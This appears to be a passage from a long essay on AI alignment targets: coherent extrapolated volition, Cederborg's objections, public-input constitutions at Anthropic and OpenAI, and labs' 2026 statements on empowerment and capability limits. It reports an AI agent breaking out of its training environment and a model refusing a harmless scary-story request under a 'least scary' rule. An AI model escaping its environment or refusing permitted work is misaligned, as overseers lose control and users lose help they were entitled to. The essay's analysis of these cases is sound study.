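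The system would model people's minds to predict the result of the extra years of growing up, without anyone living through them. The prediction would have a margin of error. For example, the system might predict with 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposition.

### How the system handles conflict

Yudkowsky names three things that can make a person's extrapolated wishes unreliable. Spread is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if they had one and complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as they are now. They would agree with a short-distance wish as soon as they heard the explanation, but would find a long-distance one incomprehensible.

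Wishes cohere when many people hold them strongly, with little spread or muddle, and there is no strong opposition. A weak, muddled preference among 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference among 10%. Arrow's theorem does not apply directly to the system because it would use the strength of people's preferences. But the system would need a way to compare that strength between people, a problem that Harsanyi's theorem also leaves open. Yudkowsky mentions strong emotions and settled convictions as signs of a strong wish, but gives no common unit for comparing them.

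Yudkowsky would require more agreement before the system steers humanity towards a particular future than before it prevents one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons that nobody alive could understand. He would not have the system fill people's lives with cheesecake on that basis, but he would have it stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

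Where wishes diverge, the system leaves options open and waits for people to decide. If it cannot make sense of humanity's wishes at all, it calls a programmer or shuts down. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article last revised in 2023, Yudkowsky says the system should stop a machine that turns people into paperclips, because nearly everyone would want that protection. It should not interfere with pizza toppings, since people would go on disagreeing about them.

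This is much less demanding than the complete ranking that Hayek thought a central planner would need. But a very powerful system cannot stay neutral in every dispute. If half of humanity came to think that farming animals was terribly wrong and the other half did not, a system that left the matter alone would let the farms continue.

Yudkowsky changed his mind about these rules while writing the 2004 paper. He worried that requiring broad agreement for every change would make it too hard for people to correct the programmers' mistakes. He concluded that a side that won strongly enough might need the power to rewrite the whole procedure. That would make errors easier to fix but weaken the protection for people who object.

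### Why Yudkowsky rejected a list of values

Yudkowsky rejected the short list of principles that many people who thought about AI and morality in 2004 wanted to give the system. He thought this approach would fail even if the system understood the principles perfectly, because human psychology contains hundreds of drives and a system that followed ten principles would ignore everything they left out. For example, it might protect people from harm by taking away their liberty. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell later formalized this worry in a theorem about unmentioned features.

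A list would also freeze the morality of the time. Much of what Americans accepted in 2000 would have horrified their ancestors in 1800, and slavery once seemed normal to people who considered themselves decent. Yudkowsky expected some common practice of his day to look just as bad to later generations. He also thought the programmers, whom he called "ordinary shmucks", had no right to a larger say than anyone else.

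He tested this by imagining that members of al-Qaeda were about to build a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. He would advise them not to program in their present values, and they would advise him the same. Each side could agree that the other should extrapolate what everyone would want if they knew more and thought more, so he concluded that he should do so himself. The later article replaces the terrorists with the ancient Greeks, who might have told a superintelligence to fill the future with glorious deaths in battle.

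People with different values might accept CEV before anyone knows what it would recommend. Yudkowsky compares them to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree to let experiments decide. Electrons, however, have a mass whatever the physicists believe. If people's values have no shared answer to converge on, agreeing on a method postpones the dispute until the result comes out, and by then the losers may be unable to resist.

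Yudkowsky refused to write any values into the system, even a bill of rights. He accepted as "a real possibility" that 80% of humanity might vote to take away the other 20%'s say. When a correspondent objected, he replied that a system can learn that a right is inalienable only from people who believe it is. He guessed that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. As protection, he offered a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or stop it.

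A Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome and could veto it, brings back some of the problem that CEV was supposed to solve. An ancient Greek judge might reject a good future because it contained no glorious deaths. But if nobody looks, nobody will catch a programming error. Yudkowsky would accept the judge because he thinks the programmers may switch the system off but not steer it.

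### Later revisions

By the time of the later article, Yudkowsky considered CEV far too difficult for anyone's first attempt at advanced AI. The system would act on its own, without a limit on its task, and even a phrase like "know more" is complicated and depends on value judgments. He thought developers should start with a system that performs a limited task, then build a second system with CEV as its goal, which they would have agreed on in advance.

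He also took more seriously the possibility that most people would be selfish however well they reflected. Suppose 90% of humanity would, on reflection, allow people to create artificial minds and enslave them. The minds would have no vote, and the 90% might want this strongly enough to outweigh everyone else's objections.

His answer was to add a check. The system would first compute everyone's CEV, then a separate CEV for the people who had contributed to the project. The contributors' CEV could accept or reject the first result but not edit it. If it rejected the result, the system would recompute everyone's CEV, leaving out the parts of each person that would act without concern for others if they had unchecked power. If the contributors' CEV rejected the new result too, the system would shut down.

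Yudkowsky defends the exclusion as poetic justice, since people who think it acceptable to impose their will on others can hardly complain when others exclude that part of them. The check might well prevent a catastrophe, but it gives the project's contributors a power that nobody else has, and someone must decide which motives show too little concern for others.

### Different ways to idealise a person

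CEV also shares the first difficulty of any written goal, because the predicted wishes are a proxy for what people would really want. If the prediction contains a systematic error, a superintelligence would optimise very strongly for that error. Nobody could check the prediction, because nobody has yet had the extra fifty years of growing up that it assumes.

The conditions also allow several answers. Suppose Anna is devout and wants both stronger faith and more knowledge. If the procedure strengthens her faith first, she may interpret everything she learns afterward according to that faith. If it first teaches her history and biology, she may no longer want stronger faith. Either way, she knows more and is closer to the person she originally wished to be, so someone has to choose the order.

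Yudkowsky saw this problem. He would let the system try two orders of evaluation and vary how far it extrapolated, as long as it was looking only for agreement. He would also allow the programmers about three attempts at the whole project. Choosing among three outcomes gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future, while someone who made sixteen attempts would be looking for the outcome that suited her. He accepted that different starting definitions might settle on different final ones, each best by its own standard, as long as they all led somewhere good to live, but people who disagree about what makes a place good to live might object strongly.

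The procedure also needs a list of people to extrapolate. In his later article, Yudkowsky includes everyone alive, even young children and tribes who have never heard of AI, and leaves out animals and the dead. He does so partly for practical reasons, since living people can object if a project ignores them, and their extrapolated wishes can still include protection for animals. But a vegan would then have to spend some of her influence on protecting animals, while a meat-eater could spend all of his elsewhere. The starting list therefore affects the result even though the system can revise it later.

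Unlike a fixed list of values, CEV can correct some of its programmers' moral mistakes. But it can only correct mistakes that the extrapolated people would recognise, and the programmers' definitions determine who those people are.

### Whether reflection brings people together

Yudkowsky expected a good deal of agreement, because some disputes rest on factual mistakes or poor reasoning, and others on impulses people would rather not have. He also argued that hatreds tend to cancel out, since each side in a feud wants to hurt the other, while the wishes of people who loved everyone, like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up. But he accepted that there might be nothing humanity wants in this sense, and insisted that the system must then report this rather than force an answer.

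*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, argues in detail for expecting much less agreement. It examines whether most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and be motivated to pursue it. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in a companion essay that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value, so the agreement would have to be very precise.

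People from very different cultures already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this agreement may end once everybody has plenty of these goods, because they are useful for almost any purpose. For example, someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only the satisfaction of preferences both want to cure malaria today. With much more advanced technology, the first might aim for a state of constant bliss in which people hardly have preferences, which the second might find almost worthless.

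Some current agreement is also a result of pressure. The US government was pressing the Mormon Church to give up polygamy when the church did so in 1890, after its president reported a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may diverge as they do more. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot will still be close together, but over a hundred miles a small difference in direction will take them far apart.

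The comparison with walkers assumes that reflection has no common destination. If good arguments lead people towards the same conclusions, reflecting for longer could bring them closer together. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the history of slavery, democracy and women's rights weak evidence that this happens, because people with modern values will naturally see any movement towards those values as progress. Liberal values may have spread because they suit industrial economies, or because of who won the major wars. Past reforms also depended heavily on mistreated people speaking up for themselves, and the more than 70 billion land animals that die in factory farms each year cannot do that.

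Superintelligent advisers could correct people's factual mistakes and obvious errors of logic. But people might choose advisers who share their basic outlook, as politicians do, or ignore advice they dislike. Someone may suspect that after centuries of ethical reflection she would give her money to strangers rather than spend it on a birthday present for her partner, and still buy the present. Wealth doesn't seem to make people much more generous either. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

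Their main argument applies whether or not there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. If there are, the correct view may be so strange that people refuse to act on it or avoid learning it. If there are not, nothing beyond people's own starting points would lead them to agree. Even two people who became utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. They would also have to agree on how to reflect, including how much to trust their intuitions and how far they may move from their original views.

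The essay makes a strong case against using CEV as a complete social objective, but a much weaker one against a limited version. Yudkowsky suggested that the system might provide only "emergency first aid", such as preventing extinction. People can agree on such measures while disagreeing about the best possible experience, though that agreement would leave most of the future undecided.

Researchers could test a small part of the dispute by asking a random sample of people about moral questions, giving half of them balanced information and several days of discussion, and then comparing how much people disagreed within each half. If the informed half disagreed less, that would support Yudkowsky's claim that ignorance causes some disagreement. But having the same discussion leaders or wanting to get along could produce the same result, and an experiment lasting a few days can't show where people's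 views would end up after thousands of years.

Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in trade between people who still disagree. Most people might be content with a pleasant civilisation in the Milky Way, while a small group of utilitarians might want as much happiness as possible. If the utilitarians got all the other galaxies, both sides would have nearly everything they wanted. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. The essay's arguments persuaded him to raise his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

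But trade also gives people a reason to make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat animals unless he gives her resources. Carrying out a few such threats could destroy much of the future's value, particularly if suffering counts for more than happiness or takes fewer resources to produce.

### Individuals and the combined will of a group

Thomas Cederborg found a severe version of this problem in parliamentary CEV, in which delegates representing each person's extrapolated wishes negotiate over what the AI system should do. If they fail to agree, the system picks one person at random and does what that person wants. This seems fair, since everyone has the same chance of being picked.

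The post *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* imagines a small minority of fanatics who believe that a good AI system has a duty to punish heretics. If negotiations failed and the system picked a fanatic, it would do everything it could to make the heretics suffer. The heretics' delegates would therefore agree to terrible suffering rather than risk something even worse.

In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky agreed and gave figures. Suppose that 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Even if every other possible winner would create heaven, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, to the people outside that 1%. They would do better to accept a future worth nothing to them, so the 1% can demand control of everything in return for not creating hell. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot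 this flaw, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV.

Cederborg also shows that such a system rewards malice. A man who wants everyone else to suffer can agree to drop the demand in exchange for extra resources, and the worse the suffering he wants, the more he can get. Other deals could divide the victims. For example, heretics willing to convert might escape punishment by agreeing that the system should punish those who were unwilling.

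One remedy is to stop using the lottery. Yudkowsky's original rules would also help, because they make it easier to block a plan than to carry one out, and the heretics would object very strongly. But Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, argues that the trouble extends to any AI system that serves the combined will of a group. He compares a group's relation to its members with a man's relation to his cells. Suppose Gregg wants to upload his mind to a computer and leave no living cells behind. A system that does what Gregg wants will kill all his cells without malfunctioning, because Gregg and his cells are different things. A system that does what a group wants can likewise harm a member without any error in its code or its definition of the group's will.

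The comparison is useful against the assumption that a correct version of CEV could not hurt anyone. It does not show that harm is likely, since people, unlike cells, can argue and vote. How often a group's will would harm a member depends on how the system combines people's wishes.

Cederborg suggests giving each person a say over which wishes about her the system counts. The system would count another person's wish about her only if the wish showed concern for her well-being or she approved of counting it. The system would therefore ignore the fanatics' wish to punish heretics, so the fanatics would have nothing to bargain with. Unlike a sum of utilities, the rule would not let a large enough majority outvote her.

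But the rule would need careful definitions. A fanatic may believe that punishing a heretic will save her soul, and so see the punishment as concern for her well-being. A violent man would not approve of other people's wish to restrain him. Making exceptions for such cases would bring back the argument over whose values to write in. Cederborg presents the rule as a direction to explore and thinks that such influence is necessary but far from sufficient for a safe system.

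Some readers thought the fanatics' threat worked only because the example set no limit on how bad outcomes could get. With a limit, the threatened outcome may be hardly worse than the negotiated one, so the heretics would have no reason to give in. Cederborg replied that a superintelligence told to hurt people as much as possible would find something far worse than any human could imagine. Another reader proposed that no one should have to exist in an outcome without consenting to it, and that people could have all knowledge of themselves erased from others' minds. This would not satisfy the fanatics, who object on principle to any AI system that lets heretics go unpunished, whoever they are.

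A stricter safeguard would forbid the system from doing anything that leaves someone worse off, by their own values, than if nobody had built it. A reader of Cederborg's later post thought that useful agreements would still be possible under this rule. Suppose a fanatic gains a point for each cake he receives and loses one for each cake a heretic receives. If he gets eleven cakes and nine heretics get one each, he is still two points better off, and nearly everyone would consider this outcome more just than torture.

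Cederborg replied with the example of Bob, who would rather have no AI system than one that fails to punish heretics, however many cakes he gets. No powerful system can satisfy the rule if there is even one person like Bob and one heretic who strongly objects to punishment. The reader thought there was a 20% chance that people like Bob would rule out every possible agreement, and a 50% chance that some agreement would avoid conflicting with Bob's principles, for example by creating a system that was unable to punish anyone and so had no duty to.

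Much depends on whether Bob's view would survive extrapolation. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants to kill Steve but disapproves of his own hatred, so he would change his mind if he became the person he wishes to be. Bob approves of his wish to punish, so although more knowledge might persuade him to give it up, becoming a better person by his own standards might make him more determined.

Another commenter doubted that anyone would build such a system, because developers would find it easier and safer to build AI that follows instructions. Cederborg replied that people could later use an instruction-following system to build one that served humanity's combined will, much as Yudkowsky had proposed. They might do so in a hurry if the governments in control feared losing power to a rival movement. An instruction-following system could help them analyse proposals, but they could not ask it for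 the right way to combine everyone's values without first telling it what counted as right.

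## Asking the public to write an AI system's rules

Coherent extrapolated volition depends on predicting what people would want after years of further thought. A developer can instead ask people what they want now and train a system on the answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that experiments with public input into AI. About a thousand Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on them. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) say they believe the result was the first language model trained on principles that members of the public had supplied collectively.

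The experiment used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training a model on written principles. A grader model compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." A reward model then learns from these choices. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate written principles much more easily than the opaque choices of paid raters. But Anthropic's employees had chosen Claude's principles themselves.

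### From votes to principles

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population in age, gender, income and region, but it could not balance the sample by race. Participants also had to have read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family in recent months, because pilots without this filter had produced confused or irrelevant statements. The filter made the results more usable, but it excluded people who paid no attention to AI, even though a chatbot's behaviour may affect them too.

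Participants used Polis, an online platform where people write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, and participants had to cast 30 votes before adding their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were duplicates, hateful, unclear or outside what a constitution could change, which left 275.

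Polis sorts voters into groups by how similarly they vote, and here it found two. Before the researchers removed invalid participants, one group had 708 members and the other 386. They scored each statement by multiplying the share of the first group that agreed with it by the share of the second. If everyone in the larger group agreed and 40% of the smaller group did, about 79% of all voters would be in favour, but the statement would score 0.4. This stops the larger group from simply outvoting the smaller one.

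It helps a minority much less if that minority is too small or scattered to form its own group. If 5% of each group rejected a statement on religious grounds and everyone else agreed, the statement would score about 0.9 and pass easily.

The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each. The median statement scored 0.70 and was left out. The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had the same number, because they knew that training worked with a text of roughly that size. They did not base the cut-off on how much agreement they thought legitimacy required.

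Finally, the team merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, producing 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's version. About half the ideas in the two texts overlapped. The public's version emphasised objectivity and access for people with disabilities more, and it more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

### What the public's rules changed

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did almost equally well on a broad test of knowledge and language (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the standard one) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Human raters found the two about equally helpful but judged the standard model slightly more harmless. The margin was equivalent to preferring it in about 53%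 of comparisons and was only just statistically significant.

The public model was more likely to answer questions of fact. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the landing was real, while the standard model declined to take a position. However, the public model declined to answer political survey questions more often than the standard model did. Its answers were also two to three percentage points less similar to each political group's answers than the standard model's were.

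These differences fit the two texts, but Huang and colleagues couldn't directly measure how well a model followed its constitution. They also saw a rule produce a bad result. One of the public's principles favours the response that is "least scary", and when a user asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused. Few of the people who voted for that rule can have wanted it to rule out scary stories. Like the contract for peas that didn't mention hurricanes, the rule left out an exception that the people who wrote it would probably have taken for granted.

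Technical decisions also changed the effect of the public's rules. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), an earlier account of the project, reports that the first models put so much emphasis on harmlessness that they answered "hey" with an apology for their previous responses. The developers fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight in training. Participants did not vote on that weight, though it may have mattered more than the wording of many principles.

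### One contested statement

The researchers' 21 examples included two opposing statements that they had labelled potentially controversial. One was that an AI system should put "the collective or common good" ahead of individual preferences or rights, and the other was that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The town that required everyone to have an injection faced the same conflict.

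Only Americans who already followed AI news could vote on the first statement. Huang and colleagues accept that their results are unlikely to reflect other publics, and views about the individual and the collective can be expected to differ between countries.

The wording limited what voters could express. Someone who would restrict liberty to stop an epidemic, but not to make people exercise, could neither fully agree nor fully disagree. A statement about when the common good should come first might have won more support, or at least revealed what people disagreed about. The researchers, rather than the public, wrote this pair of statements and so framed the issue as a choice between two absolute priorities.

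Neither statement won enough agreement across the two groups, so the researchers dropped both. But the words "common good" still appeared in one of the principles. Participants had separately written that AI should encourage the common good, inspire peaceful dialogue and help communities flourish, and the researchers combined these three ideas into that principle. Three researchers had each merged duplicates independently, then settled their differences by consensus. Another principle favours the response that "most respects human autonomy".

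The finished constitution therefore supports both the common good and autonomy without specifying which should give way when they conflict. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model. If an official in the town asked the public model whether to enforce the injection, it could decline to take sides, but any advice it gave would depend on a balance between the two values that participants had not approved.

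The researchers had labelled eight of their 21 example statements potentially controversial, including ones about free speech, historical injustice and support for democracy. Only one of the eight, about conspiracy theories, has a close counterpart in the final text. At least nine of the 21, mostly uncontroversial ones, reappear in nearly the same words, and five of those nine came from Anthropic's constitution.

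Huang and colleagues think the examples probably made little difference, because participants soon had 275 statements to vote on. They may be right, since most people would support a rule against torture whoever proposed it. But the examples probably account for some of the overlap between the public's constitution and Anthropic's.

### OpenAI's version

OpenAI began funding experiments in public input in 2023 and later set up a team to build the results into its products, according to OODA Loop, a technology news site. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares public opinion with the company's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The study recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. All of them could read English.

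Participants ranked four possible answers to each of five to 20 prompts, instead of writing rules, and explained their choices. OpenAI had chosen prompts where the best answer was a matter of opinion. A language model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

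Concrete cases are less vague than principles, because a person ranking an answer can see what she is endorsing. But the 80% figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Model Spec. OpenAI notes that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that reading, which could make the Model Spec look closer to public opinion than it is.

Researchers and a language model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the announcement, lists some outcomes. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience about any politician or party, as long as it does not exploit particular people's characteristics to manipulate them. Many participants wanted models to tailor political content to particular audiences, but OpenAI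 refused because this could be used to target individual voters on a large scale. A large share supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI postponed this until it had better safeguards.

OpenAI's refusal on political content is easy to defend. A participant who judges one tailored message cannot see how a hundred million such messages would affect an election. This is the problem of externalities again, and adding up individual preferences would not solve it. But OpenAI could have explained the risk to participants and asked them again. It did not take its final proposals back to them. It also says it is less likely to adopt a public proposal that affects the more fundamental parts of the Model Spec.

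In a follow-up, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released the criteria that participants had rated or written for judging answers. The full version has about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, and many of the criteria conflict. A shorter "core" version keeps at most four compatible, highly rated criteria for each prompt. For example, one prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny (a man having several wives) in rural Senegal. The full version includes a criterion against religious commentary unless the user asks for it and another in favor of relevant Islamic context, but the core version keeps neither.

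Both versions predicted the group's average ranking of new answers about equally well, matching it on roughly three-quarters of pairs. Deleting the conflicts therefore barely affected these predictions. But that is weak evidence that the deleted criteria didn't matter, since a small minority can hold a view strongly without moving the average much. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

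### Drafting statements for a group

Both companies' studies collected separate judgments and combined them afterwards. Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, that also lets people respond to a draft. It is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people reach agreement through open discussion. Each member of a group writes an opinion on a political or social question. The system drafts a statement for the whole group, the members criticise it, and the system revises it. The researchers trained it to write statements that the group would rate highly.

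*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) tested an AI mediator in experiments with 5,734 participants. People preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided after the process, whereas just reading one another's opinions did not bring them closer.

The high ratings for clarity and information suggest that the system, though trained for approval, did not write statements too vague for anyone to object to. Tessler and colleagues also found that it gave dissenting views a prominent place in the group's statements rather than simply siding with the majority. In the town, such a statement might record that most residents favour compulsory injections, that some consider them a violation of their bodies, and that both sides would accept an exemption for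 people who work alone. A vote on separate statements could easily miss that compromise.

Even so, recording an objection doesn't give the objector any power over what happens next. The mediator also learned to win approval, and people could come to share a view because the statement persuaded them rather than because they understood one another. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM commentary on the study, accepts its statistical findings but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships on which democratic participation depends.

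### Whether agreement is enough

Keeping only points of agreement can be a reasonable way to respect pluralism. If people have deep and conflicting views about liberty and welfare, a chatbot they all use arguably shouldn't promote one side. Yudkowsky similarly wanted a superintelligence to act where people's wishes agreed and leave other matters alone. The public model's tendency to decline political questions looks like this kind of restraint. Huang and colleagues also found that most statements were not very divisive. For the median statement, the votes for and against differed by 75 percentage points, which they take as a sign that public input could cross partisan lines.

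But people agree more readily on general principles than on how to apply them. Nearly everyone wants a chatbot to be fair, but people disagree about whether a particular answer is fair. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya et al., 2024), an experiment on mental health questions, found objectives that at least 96% of the US public supported, give or take two points. Mental health experts then wrote the detailed rules for meeting them. This is sensible when the remaining questions are medical, but when an objective covers both a patient's safety and her right to decide for herself, the experts also have to settle a dispute about values.

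Leaving out a divisive question is therefore respectful only when the system can leave the decision to the people concerned. A chatbot can often do that by setting out both sides, but an AI system that ran the town's health plan would have to either enforce the injection or allow exemptions. The more an AI system acts on its own, the more of its important decisions are likely to involve questions that a consensus filter leaves out.

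### Fair procedures and the final decision

A defender of public input can reply that legitimacy has never required consensus. Huang and colleagues draw on Gabriel, who argued that developers should look for principles widely regarded as fair rather than the true moral theory. People may accept a process that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage even if they dislike its results. Voters who lose an election usually accept the winner because the process was fair in this way and because they can try again at the next one.

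This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that disagreement makes a legitimate constitution impossible. It also weakens the case for dropping divisive statements. If a fair procedure can justify a rule that some people reject, the public could debate the conflict between liberty and the common good, vote on a rule for particular cases, protect some rights from the majority, and revise the rule later. Dissenters would know what they had lost and could campaign to change the rule, whereas they may not know that anyone has decided against them if the conflict is settled through a model's training.

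The Anthropic experiment met only part of this standard. Participants had equal votes, but the researchers chose the examples, the cut-off and the final wording. Participants did not discuss the statements with one another, vote on the finished text or get a second round after seeing how the model behaved. Anthropic did publish its judgment calls, which is valuable because critics can challenge choices that developers usually keep to themselves.

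Several projects from 2026 try to improve the procedure. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for generating principles from people's reasons and values as well as their preferences. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that countries developing their own models repeatedly draft, test, criticise and revise a constitution with public participation. A second round could have caught the rule against scary responses. In *Who is the public?*, Dai (2026) wants to build evaluations of AI systems from people's experiences of using them, which would reveal problems that nobody thinks of when voting on principles.

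Better procedures still need some power over the developer. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) distinguishes alignment from collective control, which also depends on who takes part at each stage, which decisions are open to them, and how their input affects the outcome. By that standard, the consultations at Anthropic and OpenAI gave the public little control. Anthropic told participants that the team would use their rules to directly instruct its chatbot, but the team applied them to a small research model. OpenAI's reviewers could reject any proposal, and its *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a public feedback mechanism. A survey of the field, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), concludes that developers have explored democratic methods but do not seem to have "meaningfully adopted" them.

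Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, finds this frustrating because Anthropic's own research had shown that public input was practical and led to different rules. He argues that only democratic authorisation can make such rules legitimate, and proposes that the public take part directly in drafting them. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would go beyond a model's rules and have a citizens' assembly influence how fast developers build powerful AI. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Such an assembly could set its own agenda, unlike participants in the companies' studies, but it would need governments or companies to carry out its decisions.

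A binding vote would also carry risks. If OpenAI had been required to follow its participants' preferences, it might have had to allow political messages tailored to individual voters, and that decision would have affected people outside the sample too. A developer or a court could have a limited power to return such a proposal for a second vote, provided it published its reasons and the vote took place by a set deadline. The public would then hear the objection before deciding, and the developer could delay a dangerous rule but not block it permanently.

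## What AI companies say society should aim for

Developers decide how much of the public's advice to follow, so their own views about what society should aim for matter a lot. OpenAI and Anthropic both published theirs in 2026. OpenAI came close to stating a social objective, which is to maximise human empowerment. Anthropic did not name anything to maximise and mostly set limits on what its model may do.

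### OpenAI's case for empowerment

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published a short statement of the company's aims. *People must remain in control of the future* begins with the belief that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and leave people in charge of where the world is heading. Altman and Brockman treat this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

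OpenAI's explanations of "empowerment" are loose. OpenAI's *Our approach to public policy* describes it as helping people achieve their goals, learn more and pursue what matters most to them. But if a farmer and a mining company want the same valley, an AI system can help either one get it, but not both. Elsewhere OpenAI says it wants to empower people broadly, and that a future with widely distributed power is safer. In its list of principles, OpenAI also says that democratic processes, not just AI labs, should settle key decisions about AI. Both additions concern how power is distributed, which the word "maximize" doesn't specify.

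The statement also proposes rules for all the leading labs. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the labs would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may be relative to people, and would loosen them as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before passing each threshold, a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards. The test at the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman want the labs to share these rules so that cautious ones do not fall behind. They say that an AI agent broke out of its training environment, that OpenAI responded in September by temporarily halting work on its strongest models, including tests, and that the pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage.

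According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, OpenAI wants to limit even a perfectly aligned system because it thinks people might be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding. Such a system might give people everything they wanted, but they would still have no way to check its work or to change course if their wishes changed.

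OpenAI's preferred measure for the limits is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text (lower is better). If a model always gave the actual next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) had proposed the measure a week earlier as a basis for shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and doesn't capture what models gain from reasoning step by step. A lab close to the limit could therefore make its model more capable by letting it reason for longer, without changing its perplexity. That would be a case of proxy failure, and OpenAI's plan to also use other evaluations would only partly prevent it.

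In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary that borrows OpenAI's title, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that did not. They leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. But Downes overstates this, because a duty to prove that safeguards work can stop a project if somebody other than the developer judges the proof.

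### Power that no longer needs people

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser on AI, addresses the same subject in *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay published on 18 November and adapted from a lecture he gave at Harvard in October. He states that the views are his and not necessarily OpenAI's. By "silent consensus" he means the AI industry's belief that machines will inevitably replace people as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told the audience that people share this belief because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

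Ball rejects the belief, arguing that those who hold it have overestimated how quickly AI displaces people. He thinks that if someone had described today's AI systems to them five or ten years ago, they would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is fair evidence about how quickly AI displaces people, but little evidence about how many it will eventually displace. Ball acknowledges that he could be wrong. If companies run entirely by AI begin to outcompete those run by people, he expects that society may have to give up many basic principles of liberalism.

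Ball (2026) gave a fuller account of the danger in August in another personal post, *Introducing Intelligence Age*. He argues that rulers have always needed large numbers of people to cooperate: soldiers and police to use force, officials to run the state, and workers to pay taxes. AI may soon allow a government to use force without soldiers and to raise its revenue from data centres. Ball points out that such a government could ignore most of its citizens even if elections continued.

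Ball wants a balance of power in which no small group can dominate the rest. He does not want power dispersed as widely as possible, because a world in which any malicious person can easily harm millions has also gone wrong. His principles include protecting individual autonomy, even if that means somewhat less security and economic growth, and keeping human institutions in charge of world affairs. He also wants high-stakes actions by AI systems to be traceable to a responsible person or organisation, while letting people use AI anonymously in many settings. He admits that these principles are in tension, and he offers no formula for weighing them.

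Ball thinks a person's power depends partly on whether others need her cooperation, so having power is different from having many options. Suppose an automated state pays every citizen a generous income. A citizen can travel, study and buy much more than her grandparents could. But the state no longer needs her labour or her taxes, so she has little to bargain with if it decides to stop paying. This outcome advances one of OpenAI's two aims and sets back the other, because she has more options but less control over the future.

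### Claude's constitution

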